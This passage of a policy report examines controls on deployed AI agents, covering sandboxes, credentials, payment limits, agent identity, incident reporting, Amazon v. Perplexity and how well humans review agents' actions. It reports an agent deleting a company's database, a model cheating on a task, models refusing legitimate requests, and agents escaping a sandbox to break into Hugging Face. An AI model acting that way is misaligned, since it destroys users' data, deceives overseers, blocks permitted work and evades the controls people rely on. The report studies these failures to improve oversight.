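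PocketOS also shows the limits of McCann's remedy. Railway's interface checked the agent's command and accepted it because the token allowed deletion. With the same permissions, a gate that every action must pass through would also have accepted it. McCann acknowledges that such a system "faithfully executes the bad policy". Coding agents are also harder to control this way, because "run this command" could be a single permitted request that covers thousands of different effects. To tell them apart, the gate would have to analyse the command, which brings back the problem it was meant to avoid.

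The claim holds only in a narrower form. A system's design can sometimes guarantee that every action is checked, which training and monitoring cannot do, but it cannot guarantee that the check applies the right limit. Developers would also have to rebuild most existing agent software to meet McCann's standard, and they cannot rebuild the shops and hosts on which their agents act.

### The model provider's training and access controls

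Training is the control most likely to help in situations nobody foresaw, because a model may identify a step as reckless even if no rule mentions it. Training also protects every customer who uses the model.

A model's own restraint is unreliable, as Anthropic found when Opus 4.6 cheated despite its instructions. Fine-tuning can also remove that restraint, so Ansari considers controls inside the model inadequate against skilled fine-tuners.

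The drawback is that models also refuse legitimate requests. These refusals can become less common, as they did with Opus 4.6, which refused far fewer reasonable requests about safety research than its predecessors.

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can also enforce limits from outside the model. Anthropic's published limits in May 2026 allowed customers on the lowest tier 50 requests a minute, according to Ansari. A limit like this slows a runaway group of agents, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where one command did the damage. It may also delay a business with a sudden rush of genuine work. Suspending an account is more drastic because it stops all of a customer's agents, including those working properly. Neither measure affects a copy of the model that someone has downloaded.

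### The developer's permissions and sandbox

The developer's code sits between the model and its tools, so it can refuse a call before it runs. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) calls this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". In the paper's sample program, an assistant has to tell an applicant which documents a master's degree requires. It may look up the requirements and answer, but it may not send an offer of admission.

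At each step the model proposes one action. Rules outside the model either allow the action or refuse it with a reason, which goes into the model's next prompt so that it can try something else. The program stops after four steps if the task is unfinished. When the model reports that it has finished, the program accepts this only if its own records show that the look-up took place.

Handschuh and colleagues have measured a related arrangement, but not yet the effect of this one by itself. In the related arrangement, rules decide what to ask next in an intake interview, while a model phrases each question and judges whether the person answered it. The combination reached the correct decision in all 770 runs, with interviews of 4 to 96 questions. A model that had to apply the same rules itself was right in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. Of its 50 errors in those runs,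 45 were unsafe.

In a second experiment, with simulated calls to a medical helpline, the model alone was initially right in 274 of 280 runs, compared with 243 for the combination. The combination's errors came from the model that judged the callers' answers, and after the researchers corrected that model, the combination was right in 278. Rules outside a model therefore depend on the information the model gives them. A spending rule is less exposed to this problem if it takes the total from the shop's checkout instead of the model's description.

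The developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. A sandbox without the file that held Railway's token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But a sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing what is inside it, and the sandbox software can fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face.

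Both controls block some useful work. An agent may need a file or website that the developer did not expect, and will have to wait until somebody grants access. If this happens often, the developer will be tempted to grant access to everything.

### The platform's credentials, caps, confirmations and delays

A platform's controls apply to every agent that uses it, whichever model the agent runs on. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, the website of a group of technology companies and other organisations, lists blocking "at the affected system" as a separate layer from rules and approvals. A platform has four main controls of this kind:

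| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Legitimate work it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Anything outside the token's permissions | Misuse of a permission that the token does have | A task that turns out to need one more permission |
| Spending cap | Charges above a set total | The wrong purchase at an acceptable price | A genuine bulk order |
| Confirmation outside the agent's control | A serious action that nobody has approved | A mistake that the approver also overlooks | Automated work when nobody is available |
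| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss, if the owner notices in time | Data that the agent has overwritten or leaked | Prompt erasure of data that a customer wants removed |

Credentials and caps take few resources to run, but someone has to choose the right settings in advance. A safer default would protect customers who, like PocketOS, might otherwise end up with the broadest token.

A delay suits actions that are rarely urgent. Most people deleting a database can wait two days for the deletion to become permanent, so Railway's 48-hour delay blocks little legitimate work. The same delay would make a payment service or a messaging app nearly useless.

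### The payment network

Companies that process payments can stop a bad purchase even after the model, the developer and the shop have allowed it. With a single-use token like the one in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, they can refuse a charge that is too large, comes from another merchant, arrives after the deadline or repeats an earlier one.

They usually can't tell whether the buyer is getting the right goods, and they can't stop a harmful action that involves no payment. An exact spending limit can also block purchases the buyer wants. If the final tax on a $200 order is a dollar higher than the estimate, the charge fails, even though most buyers would have paid it.

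To stop rogue agents from accumulating money, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose tighter restrictions, including limits on the kinds of transaction agents may make and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They also warn that strict rules could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where identities may go unchecked and payments are hard to reverse.

### The regulator

A regulator rarely stops a particular action. It influences what companies build beforehand by auditing their controls, requiring reports of failures and imposing penalties.

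An audit can find a missing safeguard before anyone gets hurt, but a poor audit may be worse than none. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. Research cited in the paper found that TRUSTe-certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

The legal threshold determines which incidents must be reported. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation.

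Penalties give companies a reason to fix problems that other controls miss. They work only against a company the regulator can identify and reach, and they come too late for the first victim. They can also make companies overcautious. A developer that faces a large fine for one bad purchase but no penalty for refusing a hundred good ones will probably refuse too many.

### A $200 order and a $2,000 order

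The dental practice's agent may spend up to $200 on gloves and masks, including delivery, before Friday evening. Suppose the correct order comes to exactly $200, but the agent could mistakenly order ten times as much, for $2,000. Suppose also that the supplier asks the practice to confirm any order above $1,000 and holds every order for an hour before dispatch.

The table gives the result of each check, assuming that the earlier ones let the order through.

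| Check | Owner | $200 order | $2,000 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Model provider | Allowed | Model should stop and ask, but may not |
| Spending rule in the agent's software | Developer | Allowed, as it equals the ceiling | Stopped |
| Sandbox | Developer | Allowed, as the agent may visit this supplier | Allowed |
| Access token | Supplier | Allowed, as the token permits orders | Allowed |
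| Limit of five orders an hour | Supplier | Allowed | Allowed, as it is one order |
| Confirmation above $1,000 | Supplier | Not needed | Stopped unless the practice approves |
| Payment token with a $200 ceiling | Payment provider | Allowed | Stopped |
| One-hour hold | Supplier | Dispatched after an hour | Practice can still cancel |
| Audits and penalties | Regulator | Not involved | Not involved, unless such failures recur |

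Two firm ceilings stop the large order, one in the developer's software and one in the payment token. Each is a useful backup for the other only if both get the $200 figure correctly and separately. If the developer's software misreads the mandate as $2,000 and requests a payment token for that amount, both ceilings fail because of one error. The supplier's confirmation would still work, because the supplier set the $1,000 threshold itself.

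Ten separate orders of $200 would need a different check, because each is within the ceiling. The developer's software has to keep a running total, or the payment provider has to count every token issued under the same mandate.

A $200 order for the wrong gloves is the hardest case. It passes every check on the amount, and the payment provider may never learn what the practice is buying. The developer could compare the basket with the mandate, and so could the supplier if it received a copy of the mandate. Both would need a precise description of the goods, such as a product code.

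### Agent identity and tracing

The owner of each check in the table could build it alone, but other protections work only if many organisations adopt them. Chan and colleagues call these "agent infrastructure" and compare them to traffic lights and roundabouts, whereas training a model is more like giving driving lessons.

One example is a shared way to identify agents. When an agent logs in to a shop with a user's account, the shop can connect its actions to that account. But the login does not link those actions to what the agent does elsewhere, or to the actions of other agents it creates. An agent ID would identify one running agent across services and could link to the person or company responsible for it.

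Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from a workshop in August 2026:

1. The agent registers with an independent registry, which records the person or company responsible for it.
2. The registry issues an identifier that does not reveal who that is, much like a car's number plate.
3. A business that deals with the agent decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists or ask for details such as the agent's model and what it has authority to do.
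4. If the agent causes harm, the registry can disclose who is responsible through a legal process.

A supplier might check only that the identifier exists before accepting the $200 order, but ask for proof of authority before accepting the $2,000 one. Hadfield and colleagues think that companies could start with existing and proposed standards, without a new law.

Agents are harder to register than cars because someone can copy an agent, split it into several versions or merge it with another, and it may run for only a fraction of a second. Chan and colleagues warn that identification could also endanger whistleblowers by reducing anonymity, and that attackers could use leaked records to find agents worth targeting.

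The agents that most need tracing may be the least likely to carry an ID. An agent that has escaped its operator's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July, has no obvious reason to identify itself. IDs would help in such a case mainly if services restricted agents without one, but a service can't do that if it can't tell those agents from ordinary visitors.

Chan and colleagues therefore suggest separate channels for agents. A service could attract agents to its channel with faster access and simpler pages, then close the channel in an emergency without shutting out people. They think the opportunity to set up such channels may be brief, because agents will have less reason to use them once they can handle websites made for people.

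Competing ID systems could weaken all of these measures. If two groups of companies refuse to recognise each other's IDs, an agent with a valid ID from one group may be unable to deal with companies in the other. A dominant company might prefer that outcome because it would keep rivals out.

### Reversing an action

Railway could make deletions reversible on its own because it held the data. Most actions outside one company's systems need several parties to reverse them. Undoing the mistaken glove order after dispatch requires the supplier to take the goods back, the payment provider to return the money and the developer to make sure the agent doesn't order them again.

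Chan and colleagues propose shared "rollback" tools that would let people request such reversals in a standard way. The tools could also support new kinds of agreement. For example, two users might let their agents trade on condition that the deal is void if an independent party finds that one agent manipulated the other.

Shops may resist having to accept returns of agents' orders, because returns would make their sales harder to predict. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits outweigh the costs to businesses, as the United States did when it gave cardholders the right to dispute fraudulent charges. A government would also have to decide what counts as an agent's mistake, or buyers could blame the agent whenever they changed their minds.

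A shop can refund money, but some actions cannot be reversed. A stranger who has read a patient's records can't be made to forget them, and physical injuries may be permanent. Limits on these actions have to rely mainly on prevention.

### Sharing incidents

Companies that learn about a danger from someone else's accident can fix it before they have one themselves. Near misses, in which harm could have occurred but didn't, help in the same way. But companies have not agreed what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an incident as of July 2025, though it counts both harms and near misses.

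Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA, Cisco and Hugging Face, drafted a proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect such reports across the industry. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August and cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an AI system that enters another organisation's systems without authorisation, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would have to do so even if the agent had believed it was in a simulation. They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls and credentials.

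The draft sets several deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive and the others from Axios.

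The four-day deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because both companies disclosed the incident within days of learning of their part in it. The delay came before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own test. If an exchange had circulated the attacker's commands and credentials then, OpenAI might have recognised them in its own records sooner.

That would have required OpenAI to take part, and Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. OpenAI does report some incidents itself. In September it disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and promised regular reports, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. These reports can warn other companies, but OpenAI decides what goes into them. SAFE's drafters want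 independent governance so that no single company controls the findings.

SAFE also has a free-riding problem. Every member would benefit from other members' reports, but each would bear the embarrassment and legal risk of its own. Axios reports that the draft has no formal safe harbor, or legal protection for companies that volunteer damaging information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies that support the draft may still be reluctant to file reports that a plaintiff's lawyer might later obtain.

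The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as a way to learn from incidents rather than to assign blame or enforce rules. That may encourage honest reports from companies that join. Companies that stay out would need another reason to report, such as a law, an insurer's conditions or a large customer that won't buy from them otherwise.

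## Whose limit prevails when the parties disagree

Any party that controls a step an AI agent needs can enforce its own limit without the others' agreement. For example, a shop may block an agent's purchase even if the user wants it and the law allows it. The parties then need a way to decide whose limit prevails.

### Only what everyone allows

The simplest rule is that an agent may take an action only if every party allows it. Let M, D, P, R and U be the sets of actions that the model provider, developer, platform, regulator and user permit. The allowed set, A, contains the actions that are in all five:

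A = M ∩ D ∩ P ∩ R ∩ U

Suppose the manager of the dental practice lets its agent spend up to $200 on any supplies, and the agent considers four actions:

| Action | Model provider | Developer | Supplier | Regulator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order gloves for $180 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order gloves for $250 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order a prescription-only anaesthetic for $150, with no prescriber | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
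| Compare the supplier's prices with a rival's | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the $180 order is in all five sets. Software can apply this rule easily, and no party has to trust another's judgement.

The problem with the rule is that it treats every objection as a veto, whatever its purpose. The regulator's ban on the anaesthetic protects patients, while the supplier's ban on comparing prices mainly protects the supplier from competition. Adding a party can also shrink the set of allowed actions but never enlarge it. If each of the five parties permits 90% of the useful actions and their objections are unrelated, the agent may take only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of them.

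The rule also fails when somebody has a duty to act. Suppose a manufacturer recalls some gloves and the law requires the practice to return them by Friday, but the supplier doesn't let agents use its returns page. The agent isn't allowed to make the return, so it does nothing, and the practice misses the deadline. An agent can often solve this by handing the job to a person. If nobody is available in time, the parties need an order of priority as well as a list of permissions.

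### How model providers rank instructions

Model providers already rank the instructions their models receive. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every rule and instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. OpenAI's hard rules come first, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Defaults come last and apply if nobody has asked for anything else.

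According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, no developer or user can override the rule against helping to make a bomb, but a user can override the default against abusive language by asking the model to "roast" them.

Developers keep a lot of control. A travel company can restrict its assistant to travel, and the assistant should turn down a user's tax question. The developer can't remove the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. These rules protect users from serious harm, such as encouragement to hurt themselves, more than from a disappointing product.

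Anthropic distinguishes between itself, "operators" (mostly developers) and users. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Claude should treat an operator's instructions much as an employee treats a manager's, and follow reasonable ones even if the operator gives no reason. Operators can narrow what Claude does, change its defaults and decide how much users may adjust.

Anthropic also lists user protections that operators can't remove, so an operator can limit Claude's help but can't turn Claude against users. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, deceive users in ways that harm them, or help an operator break the law at users' expense.

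In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, credits Anthropic with disclosing even that its own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. But he thinks Anthropic could have been more open, because it is unclear where its more specific guidelines come from or how they rank against one another.

Neither company's ranking includes the shop. Both companies want their models to treat text on a web page as information, because obeying it would make prompt injection easy. The model should therefore consider a notice telling agents to leave, but isn't bound by it. That makes sense as a defence, but the ranking can't settle a dispute between a user who wants to buy and a shop that doesn't want the agent there. A dispute of this kind reached a US appeals court in 2026.

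### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent that the court called the Assistant. On the evidence before the appeals court, the Assistant worked like this:

1. The user asked it to do something on Amazon, such as find a product.
2. It took screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers sent back instructions for navigating the site.
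4. The user's browser carried them out, so that only the browser communicated with Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software making a request. The string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

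Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that the company intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. It also had to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even when users have willingly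 shared their passwords. In effect, she applied the intersection rule to two parties, since the customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to Stockopedia. At the hearing in June, he suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

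### The user accesses the site

On 4 August the court chose a different analogy and cancelled the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as meaning a person, and in law that includes a company. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Accessing a computer means entering the system itself, and only the user's browser had done that. The user had therefore accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity had not accessed it.

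This let the court avoid the question Chesney had answered. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, it didn't matter whether Amazon had authorised it to. The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the defendant's own systems in that case had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. Although the state law defines access more broadly, liability still depends on which person gained access or caused it.

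The judges also worried that, under Amazon's theory, people might have committed a crime just by using an AI browser. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the Ninth Circuit either. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon's claim that the Assistant might miss the best price or product was comparatively weak and abstract, and its security concerns were unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the court that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

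The ruling is narrower than a victory for users' agents in general. It judged Amazon's chance of winning on the evidence so far, and "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" is the court's own description. The law firm ZwillGen lists several questions it left open:

- whether Perplexity lacked authorisation
- whether Amazon had shown the necessary $5,000 loss
- whether a developer could be liable for its agent under other kinds of law
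- whether a developer might control an agent so closely that the developer does access the site.

The answer might also differ for an agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers. Two agents could buy the same headphones for the same customer, at the same risk to the shop, but only one developer would be exposed to a hacking claim. This distinction comes from the wording of a law against computer break-ins and is a poor guide to which agents are safe.

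### From hacking law to contract

The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

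Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended on how the Assistant communicated with Amazon, so new evidence on that point could change the result.

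Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

A ban based on terms of service shifts attention from the developer to the customer, who accepted the terms. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. If websites put up more contractual barriers, people could face serious legal risk for visiting a site without checking whether they are allowed to. But Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's clearly stated wishes.

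### Why a platform might decide

A shop has to protect its customers' accounts, and it can't judge an agent that looks like an ordinary visitor. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see people's passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage. A shop can't easily check that claim from outside, and customers may blame the shop if the claim is wrong.

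Amazon's spokesperson also argued that companies offering to buy from other businesses should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about taking part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The principle is reasonable, but Amazon has not always followed it. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes how Sarah Burzio, who owns a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, noticed orders from odd email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Amazon's experimental tool had copied her listings and was placing the orders for Amazon's customers. Burzio welcomed the orders until people began to complain.

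Outside groups were also divided. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, filed a brief supporting Amazon, while Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which also opposed Amazon's reading of the law, called the August ruling a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms.

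### Why a user might decide

Perplexity says that Amazon wants to eliminate a competitor to its own shopping agents. Whatever Amazon's motive, a large shop that excludes every other company's agent leaves its customers with only the shop's own agent, which has the most reason to favour the shop.

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, a discussion draft from June 2026, would remove this veto from certain large platforms. These platforms would have to give agents secure access, and users could switch agents without losing access to the platforms. In return, agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, face limits on the commercial use of data, and have to show websites that they had valid authorisation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would keep a registry of trusted agents and could act against those that abused users' trust.

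Loyalty matters because an agent can serve its user badly without exceeding any limit. Suppose the dental practice's agent pays $190 for gloves that another supplier sells for $120, because the first supplier pays the agent's developer a commission. The order is under the $200 ceiling, the supplier welcomes it and no law forbids it. Neither the intersection rule nor the payment checks would catch the problem.

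Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, propose that the companies behind an agent should have a legal duty to act in the user's best interests within the task the user has delegated. The duty would fall on both the company that trained the model and the one that offers the agent to users. They would have to:

- disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent
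- stop the agent from steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm users' interests
- get informed consent before using data from the task for anything else, such as advertising
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think US courts are unlikely to find that a company sending text to a language model on a user's behalf already owes the user these duties, as a human agent would. Software can't owe a duty because it isn't a legal person, and agency law requires the person being represented to control the agent directly, but users don't directly control the companies. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to create the duty, starting in fields such as finance and healthcare, where similar duties already exist.

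Private lawsuits would enforce it poorly, because the practice would probably never learn about the $120 gloves, and $70 isn't worth suing over. The brief therefore also recommends that companies report to the FTC any serious departures from users' instructions.

A duty of loyalty protects only the user. A perfectly loyal agent would help a user steal, so the businesses that deal with agents would still need some power to refuse them.

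### A shop that bans agents to protect its advertising

A large shop might ban agents because they skip the adverts it sells. In its complaint, Amazon raises a related problem. Its advertisers pay only for views by real people, so it has to detect automated visits and leave them out of the bill, RetailWire reported. Amazon denies that lost advertising is its main concern and says the Assistant would make shopping on its site worse.

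The billing problem is real, but solving it doesn't require a ban. If agents identified themselves, the shop could exclude their visits from the count. Platforms therefore have a strong case for requiring identification. Perplexity's refusal to provide it is hard to defend on grounds of user choice, because customers can choose an agent without hiding that choice from the shop.

The remaining issue is the lost advertising income. If the shop earns $2 from adverts on a typical order, and using an agent is worth $6 to the buyer, a ban preserves the shop's $2 but deprives the buyer of the $6 benefit. If the shop instead charged $3 for an order through an agent, it would be $1 better off than under the ban, and the buyer would be $3 better off.

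A shop with its own agent may still prefer the ban, since it can build adverts into that agent and keep the customer. Buyers can leave if they have plenty of other shops to choose from. If they don't, protecting advertising is a weak reason to overrule them, which supports the bill's focus on large platforms. US hacking law is unlikely to help the shop if an agent works as Comet did, but until something like Warner's bill passes, the shop can still try to block the agent and enforce its terms.

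### A bank that bans agents to stop fraud

A bank has a better reason to object, because an agent usually signs in with its user's own login details and so looks like the user. The bank can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's, and if the agent asks to send $2,000, the bank can't know that the customer authorised only $200. A bad transfer may also be much harder to reverse than a bad order for gloves. For now, the bank's objection should prevail over the customer's wishes where payments are concerned.

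A total ban is still blunt, because letting an agent read a balance is less dangerous than letting it move money, although reading the balance exposes private information. The ban will also mostly stop honest customers unless the bank can detect disguised agents.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want banks and other businesses to be able to verify, before accepting an agent's request, who the user is, which company controls the agent, and what the user has authorised. The agent would carry a short-lived, task-specific credential that could be cancelled at any time. If the user had authorised a $200 payment, the bank could then accept it and refuse one for $2,000.

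Warner's draft would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for such credentials, but wouldn't require developers to adopt them. The brief suggests making compliance a condition of joining the FTC's registry. Without that change, large platforms might have to admit agents they can't yet reliably check.

Once a bank can verify agents, the risk of fraud becomes a weaker reason for banning them all. The bank may have other motives. For example, an agent could use a customer's records from one bank to apply for a cheaper loan at another. The first bank would lose business, and could easily describe a ban on sharing the records as a security measure. A regulator could test that claim by asking whether the bank's own agent may use the same records, and whether the bank would refuse an outside agent that passed the same checks.

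## How much control makes a user responsible

Most agents leave the user some final say, such as a button that approves a payment or a setting that lets the agent carry on without asking. If something then goes wrong, every other party can argue that the user allowed it. Whether that is fair depends on how much control the user really had.

### Four conditions

It is fair to hold users responsible for an agent's action if they knew what the agent might do, could stop it, had time to judge it and took on the task freely. They need time because nobody can use the information on a screen in half a second. They also need to be free to refuse, since someone who would lose their job by refusing has not really accepted the risk. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets similar conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively, and connects them with moral responsibility.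 The overseer needs causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and intentions that fit the role.

| Condition | Consumer buying headphones | Employee told to use an agent | Company running its own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew what the agent might do | Sees the basket, but knows little about the agent's other abilities | Knows the work, but perhaps not what the agent can reach | Can read the documentation, run tests and set permissions |
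| Could stop it | Yes, if the purchase waits for approval | Only if the employer left that control on | Yes, within its own systems |
| Had time to judge | Usually, for one purchase | Not if the workload assumes quick approvals | Can add reviewers or slow the agent down |
| Took on the task freely | Yes | Often not | Yes |

A consumer who looks at the basket and approves the wrong headphones meets all four conditions for that purchase. If the agent also sends the consumer's address to a fraudulent site, the consumer doesn't meet the conditions for that disclosure, because nothing on the screen showed it.

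The employee has the least control and is often closest to the mistake. The company has the most control, although a small one such as PocketOS may know little more than a consumer about what its agent can access.

A user who does not meet a condition for responsibility at the moment of harm may still be responsible for an earlier choice. Nobody at PocketOS had time to judge the deletion, but the company had already decided where to keep the token.

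### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in a key tank, and the other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the pumps that were still cooling the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline.

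Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about a troublesome pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the control room's designers had given the operators a poor picture of the reactor's condition. The operators still got most of the blame. Similarly, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges.

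*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient shouldn't take, the blame goes to the nurse whose job has become checking the chatbot.

A "moral crumple zone" is a person who gets blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. But the person closest to a failure can still be responsible for it. A nurse who has the patient's records, ten minutes and the authority to overrule the chatbot should answer for a careless check, while a nurse who has to clear 200 recommendations before lunch is much closer to a crumple zone.

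### How often users approve

The best usage data comes from Claude Code, which until recently asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. The high approval rate for individual requests doesn't prove carelessness, since most of them are routine. Some of the rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do exercise judgement on larger questions.

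Many users avoid being asked for permission. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of people using the coding agent Codex inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers any Python program.

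New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026. Among users who have reached 750 sessions, the share is above 40%, according to Blockchain News's report on the same study. But these experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. That may be better supervision, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who stop after ten.

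### How well reviewers catch errors

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Some of that drop may be a selection effect, because people who click quickly see more requests.

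The testers were not protecting their own work, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to human approval, so the result is a poor estimate of how often developers would approve a command that threatened their own company. It is much better evidence that a confirmation screen can work as designed without people really checking what they approve.

People did better in a browser game that collected 409,000 decisions, described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were looking for them. In ordinary work threats are rare, which makes it harder to stay alert. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% approved "npm run analyze", a familiar-looking command that would have sent data to an outside server, as the log just above the request showed. Players also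 blocked harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested a slower kind of review by asking 36 people to complete six Python tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions had warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

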